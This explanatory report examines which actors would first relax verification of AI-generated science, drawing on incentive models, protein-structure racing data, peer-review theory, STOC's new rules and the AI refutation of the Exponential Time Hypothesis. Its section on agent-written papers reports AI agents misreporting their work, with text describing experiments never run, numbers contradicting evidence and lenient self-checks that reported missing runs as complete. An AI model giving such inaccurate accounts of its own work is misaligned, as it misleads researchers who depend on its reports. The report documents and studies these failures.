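# Which actors would first relax verification of AI-generated science

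## What relaxing verification means and when it pays

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a large part of some scientific work. They search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code, prove theorems and draft papers, and in many fields they produce results faster than people can check them. Companies, laboratories and governments can decide, to some extent, how much checking to require before they use or announce a result. Checking takes time, so an actor that checks less gains time on its rivals. This raises the questions of which kind of actor would check less first, and whether the others would follow or take its failures as a warning.

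No actor has announced a general policy of accepting AI findings unchecked. The evidence therefore comes directly from recent cases in which someone used or announced an AI result too soon, and by analogy from older episodes in which people relied on science before anyone had finished testing it.

### Terms

An AI-generated finding is a scientific claim, such as a proof, measurement, design or explanation, that comes mainly from an AI system. Verification is work, separate from producing the finding, that would probably expose an error in it. Examples include replications, clinical trials, expert reviews and proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. An AI system does not verify its result by testing it with a script that rests on the same mistaken assumption, because that test cannot fail.

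An actor relaxes verification when it acts on findings, or announces them, after less checking than it or its field required before. It can do so in five ways:

- Skipping the check. A battery company orders a tonne of a new electrolyte because a model predicts that it will be stable, and nobody makes a sample first.
- Shortening the check. A laboratory that used to run each experiment three times runs it once.
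- Handing the check to another AI. A journal sends a manuscript to a language model in place of two human referees.
- Deferring the check. A hospital adopts an AI-generated dosing rule in January and waits for the trial results in June.
- Closing the check to outsiders. A company's own staff test a result, and the company publishes the conclusion without the data.

The extreme case is unchecked acceptance, which means skipping the check altogether. In game theory terms, an actor that relaxes verification in any of these ways while its rivals still check in full is a defector.

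### Why checking has become the slow step

Microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent (a language model with a goal and tools to pursue it). Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which describes this case, concludes more generally that ideas have become easy to generate while tests remain slow and expensive. Cells still take as long to grow as before. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and still at an early stage.

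The tests are also still necessary. When Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, Co-Scientist picked three candidates and Peltz picked two. In live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's three worked and neither of Peltz's did. The AI did better than the expert, but nobody could have known which of its candidates would fail without testing them in the cells.

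The best figures on the imbalance come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT research group FutureTech. The study combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

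Researchers spend some of the saved time checking AI output. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports figures from Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders. Of the researchers who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. The researchers came from online panels, as Hall points out, so the sample may include too many heavy AI users. Their answers are also self-reported. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that checking takes up some of the saved time.

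The burden of verification varies by field. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that checking means reading a proof or code in mathematics and computer science, but running a laboratory test in the health and life sciences, where checking takes the largest share of researchers' saved time. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that a computer can often verify a candidate in mathematics or program search as soon as it appears, at negligible cost, whereas each biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

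Scientists already give some AI answers more attention than others. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that they followed up to clarify, check or revise the AI's output after about one request in three. They may have checked other answers at the bench or on paper without telling the chatbot. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often on requests that called for more expertise.

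### How often the findings are wrong

Whether it is careless to check less depends heavily on how often the findings are wrong, and that varies enormously with the task.

Well-defined calculations are among the more favourable cases for relaxing verification. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each extends a known result using known techniques and has a definite answer that nobody could guess or look up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. The four other agents tested got between 21 and 46 right.

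Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in every such case. A physicist who had "corrected" those answers to match the human answer key would have introduced mistakes. But each agent made only one full run, and one error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

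The same models do far worse when they have to run a whole project. You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, took 56 tasks from the past research of 42 physicists. An agent had to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write the paper. To pass, its numbers had to be right and it had to meet every requirement that the physicist considered essential. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had solved 46 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems, passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. GPT-6 Astra passed 23%. Physicists who read through Astra's failed attempts seldom found gaps in its knowledge of physics. The commonest fault, in 48% of them, was a lack of rigour, and a typical form was the circular check described above, in which the agent's test of its result depended on the assumption that was wrong. (They also found that the graders had failed nine of the 168 attempts by mistake.)

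*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on problems that nobody had yet solved. Ten scientists, most of them with current or past ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming papers and listed what a good follow-up would have to contain. Nine AI agents then wrote a paper on each, 135 in all, and submitted their code and logs. Because there was no answer key, Lee and colleagues turned the scientists' conditions into checklists and had GPT-6 Astra judge every paper four times. A paper passed a checklist item only if GPT-6 Astra passed it on that item at least three times.

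Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the checklist on integrity, which covered whether a paper gave a true account of the work behind it. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the text described work the agent had never completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults. None of the 135 met the scientists' full standard.

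The figure of 114 needs some care, partly because a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. Six of the nine agents failed on every paper, while GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15, so the average is a poor guide to the best model. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, including its own. Lee and colleagues compared the automated verdicts with the scientists' own, and the two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its research goal, but this tested scientific success more than integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different model re-grade 30 of the papers for integrity, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had.

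Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. These errors are harder to catch than invented numbers, because a simple test of whether a number appears somewhere in the files missed 87% to 95% of them.

These results bear on the idea of handing the check to another AI. In the re-analysis, a language model that verified claims against the evidence accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers as a conservative rule-based program did, although it also recognised more of the sound ones. Agents also do badly at checking their own work. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 papers and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had run all its experiments, but built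 it from an incomplete list. The check reported 41 of 41 complete when four planned runs were missing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a broad review of the field, also concludes that AI systems are better at producing research outputs than at verifying them.

A physicist who accepts GPT-6 Astra's answer to a well-posed integral without redoing the calculation takes a small risk, and may even avoid a mistake they would have made by hand. But a company is reckless if it builds a product on an agent-written paper that nobody has checked.

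### A rule for when skipping pays

The incentive comes down to a short calculation. Suppose that a check would catch every error. Let C be the cost of the check and D the value of the time saved by going without it. Let q be the chance that the finding is wrong, L the total loss if somebody acts on a false finding, and s the share of that loss that falls on the actor who accepted it. An actor that skips the check saves C and D, and on average loses q × s × L. It therefore gains by skipping when

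C + D > q·s·L

In an invented example, a check costs $0.2 million and takes time worth $1 million, so skipping it saves $1.2 million. The finding has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a false finding would do $50 million of damage, so the expected damage is $5 million. An actor gains on average by skipping if it bears less than 24% of that damage (1.2 divided by 5). An actor that bears all of it will therefore check, while one that bears a tenth expects to lose only $0.5 million and will skip. Skipping leaves that second actor $0.7 million better off on average, but makes everybody taken together at least $3.8 million worse off.

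These results are sensitive to q. At 2%, the rate at which GPT-6 Astra missed in TheoPhysEval, the expected damage is $1 million, and even an actor that bears the whole loss would do better to skip verification. At 27%, the rate at which Astra's papers failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, the break-even share drops to 9%. A paper can fail that check and still have a true conclusion, so this rate is only a rough stand-in for q. An actor learns q by checking, so one that stops checking has to rely on an old estimate, even though the models and tasks may have changed.

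The value of time also varies, and is highest in a race, such as a race for priority, the credit for publishing a finding first. Few real checks catch every error. A laboratory test that would expose only half of them prevents only half the expected damage, which doubles the break-even share in the example to 48%. Actors have most reason to drop weak, expensive tests, so biology is at more risk of relaxed verification than mathematics.

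An actor that defers the check still pays C, but it saves D and risks only the damage that builds up before the results arrive. Suppose this damage is $8 million out of the $50 million, because the actor can recall the product once it learns of the error. Then even an actor that bears the whole loss defers, because it expects to lose $0.8 million by going ahead and gains $1 million from the time saved. Careful actors that have good reason not to skip a check can therefore still have good reason to postpone it, provided that they can undo what they have done.

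### Why some actors bear so little of the loss

Actors differ most in the share s, partly because some can cause more harm than they can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines this situation. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. A power company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, just because others would pay for the rest.

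In Shavell's model, an actor chooses how much to spend on care, which makes an accident less likely. Under strict liability, where the actor must pay for any harm it causes however careful it was, an actor with few enough assets takes no care at all. Above that point, care rises with assets. Similarly, in the example above, a firm worth $5 million can lose at most a tenth of the $50 million, so it skips the check even though its owners are risking everything they have in it. The break-even share of 24% corresponds to a firm worth $12 million.

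Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, because an actor that has taken proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. On this argument, small firms would have a stronger reason to run a particular check if a court or regulator named it as proper care, though the very poorest still would not run it. Insurance alone does not solve the problem, because it can be rational to go without. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else. Shavell (2005) later analysed the remedy of requiring minimum assets or liability insurance from anyone who takes up the risky activity.

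Shavell's argument concerns money that courts can collect. A scientist can also lose their reputation or job, which raises s even if they have no assets. A rich actor can still have a small s if its victims cannot sue it or never find out what harmed them.

### Five kinds of actor

Startups gain the most from speed because they need a striking result before their money runs out, and if an error does more damage than the company is worth, customers and the public bear the rest. Established firms, such as large AI developers and drug companies, gain market position and months of sales, but they have assets and a reputation to lose, so they bear more of the damage from an error. Academic laboratories gain credit for being first and the grants that follow, but errors damage their reputations, and other researchers lose the time they spend building on a false result. Military programs gain a capability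 before an adversary has it, and soldiers and civilians bear the consequences if it fails. States gain prestige, or save weeks in an emergency, but their populations bear the harm from errors, and governments face only the consequences that voters, courts or other countries can impose.

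## University laboratories: protein structures and AI-written papers

Scientists raced each other to publish long before AI, and economists have measured how racing affects how carefully they work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists who determine protein structures. The biologists hurried most, and did their poorest work, on the proteins that mattered most to other scientists.

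### Publish now or keep working

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists have the same idea for a project, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each decides how much to invest in getting started and then, if the start succeeds, how long to work before publishing. Extra time improves the work, though by less and less. It also delays the reward and gives the rival longer to publish first. A scientist who works for a time m expects a payoff of

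e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π·a + (1 − π)·b]

Here P is the project's potential, the value of a perfect piece of work on it, and Q(m) is the share of that potential the scientist achieves in time m. The reward erodes with delay at rate r. The chance of publishing first is π, which falls as m grows. The first team gets a share a of the credit and the second team gets a smaller share b.

In an invented example that ignores any harm from the delay itself, a scientist can publish now at 80% of a project's potential, or work for three more months and reach 90%. The first team to publish gets full credit and the second gets half. With no rival, waiting is better. With a rival, waiting cuts the chance of being first from 60% to 40%, so the expected share of the credit drops from 0.8 to 0.7. Waiting is then worth 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7) and publishing now is worth 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), so the scientist publishes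 now.

P multiplies the whole expression, so a project's importance alone gives no reason to hurry. A scientist sure of having no rivals would spend as long on an important protein as on a minor one. But important projects attract more rivals, which makes scientists rush. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do the most important work fastest and worst. It also predicts more rushing where second place earns much less than first, and where rivals tend to start at about the same time.

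### The Protein Data Bank

Structural biologists, unlike researchers in most fields, can score how well a team did its work separately from how important the topic was. To find a protein's shape by X-ray crystallography, a scientist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the pattern the X-rays make. More time on the crystals gives sharper data, and more time on the model gives a better fit. The scientist decides when both are good enough, then deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that most journals and funders have required authors to use since the late 1990s.

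Hill and Stein built a quality index from three of the archive's measures:

- Resolution is the fineness of detail in the X-ray data.
- R-free is the mismatch between the model and about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building it.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at angles that real proteins seldom adopt.

The archive calculates or validates these scores itself, so authors cannot inflate them.

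The main sample contained 20,434 structures deposited up to 2018, each the first for its protein. Hill and Stein estimated a project's potential by predicting how heavily other scientists would cite it, using only facts known in advance, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank. They counted a race whenever one team released its structure after a rival had deposited its own.

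Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th, leaving aside a group of publicly funded scientists described below. The high-potential projects were 60% more likely to end in a race, though races were still uncommon (about 10% of projects against 6%). Teams finished them about two and a half months faster, on work that otherwise took 1.8 years, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The measure of time starts only when a team has its X-ray data, so it misses any rushing at the earlier crystal stage. Hill and Stein therefore gave it less weight than the quality scores.

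A gap of that size can matter for drug design. One rule of thumb is that designing a drug around a protein requires a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed the first threshold and 45% missed the second. Drug developers also made less use of proteins whose best available structure fell short. A low-quality structure may still be good enough for someone who only wants to know what the protein does.

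Other factors could explain the gap. Careless scientists might choose glamorous projects, but when Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same senior scientist, most of the difference in quality remained, though the difference in time became too uncertain to judge. Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Larger proteins do get worse scores, but allowing for size shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Important proteins could still be harder in ways that size does not capture.

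### Scientists with less reason to race

To deal with those, Hill and Stein turned to the structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that set out in the early 2000s to solve the structures of a wide range of proteins and make later discoveries easier. These groups deposited about a fifth of the structures in the sample. Their members care less about priority, and only 19% of their structures have an accompanying paper, compared with 83% for other scientists. *Race to the bottom*, an earlier policy brief by the same two economists from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), contrasts them with tenure-track researchers, who need publications to keep their jobs.

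Quality fell much less as potential rose in the structural genomics groups than among other scientists. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential, it fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups, compared with 0.65 for the others. If important proteins were simply harder, the two declines should have been about the same. The two groups did equally good work on unimportant proteins, but the structural genomics groups took slightly longer than usual on important ones, while the other scientists hurried.

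Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the slopes, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this figure conservative because the structural genomics groups sometimes publish and may race a little themselves. The comparison assumes that hidden difficulty rises with importance at the same rate in both groups. But it is much stronger evidence than the simple correlation, because it compares scientists who do the same kind of work and have different reasons to finish first.

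Quality suffered when scientists cut short the work on the structure itself. The structural genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, but largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and their work was no worse for it.

### What researchers would leave out

Archive data cannot show which steps a hurried team skips, so Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists read about an imaginary project. They told a randomly chosen half that a rival team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and told the other half that almost certainly nobody was. Those told about a rival planned to submit in 11 months, and the others in 17 months.

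The biologists also said which of six steps they would take before submitting: repeating the key experiments, running additional ones, reviewing the code, reviewing the analysis, proofreading and searching the literature. Expecting a rival lowered the average score across the six by only 3.4%, but the drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating the key experiments and running additional ones, the steps most likely to expose an error.

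Hill and Stein extended the survey to other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and received 8,237 complete answers. The effect on planned checks pointed the same way in 10 of 11 groups of researchers, and was statistically clear in nine. Fewer than one in ten people they contacted replied, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would cut corners. Respondents could answer only yes, maybe or no to each step, so a biologist who planned to repeat an experiment once instead of three times would still have said yes. The survey is therefore better at detecting skipped checks than shortened ones, and a six-month saving with so few skipped checks suggests that researchers would shorten checks considerably.

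### Who pays for the rush

Hill and Stein looked at the best deposited version of each protein and found that other scientists had later recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. But a better structure usually needs new crystals and a new experiment, which cost about $120,000. On that figure, scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving rushed work. With other assumptions about the cost of a structure, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The high figures count every repeated structure, including those that were no better than the original, so the low ones are probably a fairer guide to the cost of racing. Even some of the real improvements might have come anyway as equipment got better. None of the figures includes the delay before the first improvement appeared, which averaged 3.1 years.

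The team that rushed gets the credit for being first, while other laboratories and their funders pay for the second experiment. In the earlier calculation, this means the team gains a lot from the time saved and bears little of the loss. This favours relaxing verification even among people whose careers depend on their reputations, because publishing an imprecise structure is much less embarrassing than publishing a false one.

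The biologists relaxed verification, but they were far from accepting results unchecked. They still did the experiments, fitted the data and submitted papers to referees, and since 2013 the archive has automatically validated every structure before deposit. Most of the rushed structures were less precise, which does not make them wrong. This is evidence that competition makes academic scientists take less care, but only weak evidence that they would ever act on a finding nobody had tested.

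Structural biologists once had a custom that limited the race to publish. A team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, often in print, and others usually left that protein alone. As the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, competition increased and the custom became too hard to enforce. Laboratories now keep their projects secret. This suggests that informal restraint among authors will not survive much pressure from AI. Some journals have since tried to reduce the disadvantage of coming second, which directly targets the gap between a and b in the model, by promising to treat a paper fairly even if a rival has just published the same finding.

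### Does AI sharpen the race?

The model suggests that AI could shorten the time a scientist can safely spend improving their work, in two ways. AI makes projects easier to start, so a scientist should expect more rivals. Those rivals may also start at closer to the same time, because everyone waiting for an AI model good enough to attack a problem gets access to it in the same week.

AI could also reduce the pressure to relax verification. If a team can reach the same quality in a month instead of a year, it can publish much earlier without lowering its standards. This should help most with AI-found proofs, which a computer can check, and least in laboratory science, where the slow experiment becomes the obvious step to cut. Hill and Stein's data end in 2018, so they can't show which effect is larger.

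Researchers still fear being beaten to a result. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts writes that junior researchers in theoretical fields wonder whether to join the rush to produce machine-made proofs, and how that interacts with the risk of being scooped. They also do not know how a hiring committee would value a proof they did not come up with themselves.

In an essay quoted in Turner's *What Counts as Impact?* (2026), the biologist Ran Blekhman writes that anyone can now easily generate a plausible paper without doing any research. Blekhman argues that biology has used papers to decide on funding, jobs and promotions for a century, but that a paper is no longer good evidence of the science behind it. None of the 135 agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown* met the scientists' full standard, but a plausible paper may be enough for an author who only needs another line on a CV.

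### Cheap papers and scarce reviewers

Authors also rely on other scientists to check their work. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026), an economist at the University of York, uses a mathematical model of peer review to argue that this check can weaken when papers become easier to produce, even if every editor behaves as well as possible.

In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor can see only a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. Researchers want close scrutiny because a claim gains value by surviving it. Producing a broad paper used to take a lot of effort, which was worthwhile mainly for researchers whose claims were likely to survive. Scope therefore helped the editor direct reviewers' time to the stronger work.

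Once AI makes it easy to broaden a paper's scope, a weaker researcher can submit a paper that looks as ambitious as a stronger researcher's. The editor can respond in two main ways, and both waste reviewers' time. The editor can demand even more from ambitious papers, which makes them hard to imitate again but gives reviewers more to read. Or the editor can make imitation less rewarding by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. Eventually the editor may stop trying to tell strong papers from weak ones.

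Each hour of reviewing then establishes less knowledge. Reviewers are volunteers, and in the model they give less time when they expect it to do less good, so the amount of verified knowledge falls again. If 10% more reviewing time would yield 5% more verified knowledge, then under the simplest of Achim's assumptions about the burden of reviewing, an initial 3% loss of verified knowledge grows to about 4% as reviewers cut back.

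This is a theoretical result. The decline begins only once papers become easy enough to produce, at a threshold Achim's model doesn't specify, and it can level off. If editors could see quality directly, making papers easier to produce would not reduce verification and might increase it. Achim also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but no easier to review. That is too pessimistic for fields where software can check calculations or proofs, and Achim finds that better checking tools and better early information about quality would ease the bottleneck.

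Achim cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), which estimated that researchers produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts after they started using language models. More sophisticated prose was associated with a higher chance of publication for human-written manuscripts, but a lower chance for those written with a model's help. AI seems to have made polished writing a less reliable sign of quality.

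The evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is weaker. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years covered by the data, so the total number of reviews may hardly have changed. At some journals, the share of invitations accepted was also falling well before generative AI. Reviewers may be getting more requests than they can handle, in which case each paper would be checked less, but for a more ordinary reason than the one Achim gives.

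A field could relax verification without any laboratory or journal deciding to lower its standards, if each paper got less attention than papers used to.

### How theoretical computer scientists responded

Theoretical computer science was one of the first fields to receive large numbers of AI-written papers. Its papers consist largely of proofs, which AI has become very good at producing. The field publishes mainly through conferences, and one of the most important is the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). The STOC program committee, explaining its rules for 2027, writes that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. The 99 committee members feared too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their results.

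After long debate they voted for a set of experimental rules:

- Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, where reviewers previously saw anonymous papers.
- Every submission is public.
- An author must record a video explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but must disclose it.

The video lasts 20 to 30 minutes, and the author has to appear in it. STOC allows AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. It treats a paper as withdrawn if the team misses the video deadline. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

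The STOC committee had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of submissions shows 1,665, about 17 per committee member. Nobody can know how many there would have been without the rules, but a cap of five per person limits only the most prolific authors and does little if more people submit.

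The video requirement is a more interesting idea. In Achim's terms, the video is a signal, and AI does not make it much easier to produce because a person still has to explain the proof on camera. A determined author could read out an AI-written script, but a 20-minute script about an unfamiliar proof would be hard to deliver well.

A good talk is evidence that the authors understand their result, but only indirect evidence that the result is true. The committee left reviewers to check the proofs, and it now allows them to use language models for help with correctness and earlier work. It expects the models to "support, not replace" human judgement. The conference tightened its conditions for entry while beginning to hand part of the checking to another AI. This may well improve accuracy for proofs, but it would be riskier in a field where reviewers cannot test a claim by reading it.

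ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has also limited submissions. For 2027 it allows at most 20 papers per author, and only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. According to the STOC committee, ICLR's submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. A limit on newcomers is easy to apply, but it filters papers by their authors' publication history, so an unknown researcher with two good papers can submit only one.

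Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty to change academic hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier works, and test how well the candidate understands them. A fourth recent paper would then add nothing to an application, so candidates would have little reason to mass-produce papers.

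Huiberts reports that something similar is already common in Europe, which makes the proposal look practical. Many hiring committees there ask each applicant for three papers, and the German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a small selection. The proposal would discourage researchers from publishing in volume, but it would do much less to discourage racing. If only three papers count, being first on a famous problem may be worth even more to each candidate, and the protein data show that scientists rush most on those problems. Committees could counter some of this by questioning candidates closely about their work, because an author who has not checked a result will probably struggle to defend it.

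### Authors and the institutions that judge them

Authors gain from speed, but a conference or journal gains little from accepting a result a month earlier, and a bad result wastes its reviewers' time, tries its audience's patience and damages its reputation. If academic science relaxes verification, authors working on important problems with many rivals will most likely do so first, by shortening their checks.

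Institutions may also hesitate to tighten their standards before others do. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges them not to wait. Harlev, a PhD student in applied mathematics at Cornell, wants hiring committees to use this year's job listings to name the activities they will reward, and thinks small journals and conferences are best placed to move quickly. Huiberts expects slower institutions to follow out of self-interest, because good researchers avoid employers who judge them by how many papers they publish. Huiberts favours the change, but if the prediction is right, one institution's stricter standard could spread without a central authority.

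Even strict institutions control only whether they themselves approve a paper. STOC's call for papers required authors to post each paper publicly before the deadline of 2 November 2026, and the committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. In the three months between, anyone can read the result, build on it and credit its authors with being first, whether or not a reviewer has read the paper.

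## AI companies: machine-checked proofs and an early claim in biology

Unlike academic authors, who eventually need a journal or conference to approve their papers, AI companies don't need outside approval. OpenAI and Anthropic post AI-generated findings on their own websites and in public code repositories, and each decides how much to verify them first. In autumn 2026 they handled mathematics and biology quite differently.

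### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a standard problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values to a set of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition names three variables and is met if at least one of them has the required value. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero.

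On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs less. Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow writes with fellow computer scientist Bill Gasarch. Apart from a minor factor, it is

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

where O hides a constant. The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn however small c is. That makes the hypothesis false. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the constant, and with logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when n is 2^100 and still 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

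Nobody will use this algorithm in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. A false refutation would therefore have broken no software. It would mainly have harmed computer scientists, who had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Their results have now lost their support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

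### What a Lean proof guarantees

OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper. To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes the theorem as a formal statement and breaks the proof into steps so basic that a computer can confirm each one follows. If a single step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts.

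Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a textbook theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a highest value. Stated correctly, the theorem is that there is a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. If the translator swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", the statement becomes that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivial because each point can be paired with itself. Lean would accept a proof of the swapped version, and someone who did not read the formal statement would think the real theorem had been proved.

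In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, described in the same June 2026 paper, 19% of an AI system's formal translations changed the meaning in some way. AI systems became much better at such translation over the summer, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, so the best current ones probably have a lower rate.

Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, but this is much quicker than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's October papers takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's library, which leaves little room for a misleading translation. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider read the Lean statement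 and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. The Lean proof establishes that the hypothesis is false, but not the exact speed given in the paper.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the written proof can also differ from the formal one, using OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if the written proof contains mistakes. But a mathematician who reuses a step from the written proof could repeat an error.

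Lean can accept a proof that no human understands, which is one reason STOC now asks authors to explain their work on video.

### How researchers responded to the refutation

Two days after the release, Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a further simplification a month later. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof.

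Anthropic published its own refutation shortly after OpenAI's. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October. Anthropic could perhaps have claimed priority by announcing the result at once, but it did not rush out a bare claim. It may have spent the next ten days checking the result, or just writing the paper.

Fortnow accepted the proof without reading it, but he may not have been relaxing verification, since mathematicians have always done this to some extent. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he writes that he assumes a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, but that he has given up on fully understanding several celebrated theorems and trusts the authors and other readers. In this case there was a computer-checked proof, and other people had already found shorter arguments. Few new theorems have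 that much support after two days.

### The release of 6 October

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released far more with much less checking. It posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model on 372 open problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, put the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

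Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. They may have counted different things, and OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. On either figure, most of the results came without a complete machine-checked proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the complete proofs matched the original problems.

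OpenAI warned in its repository notes that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Lean is very good at catching errors of this kind. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. The withdrawn and repaired manuscripts make up about 2% of the total, but this counts only errors found in four days, when hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers.

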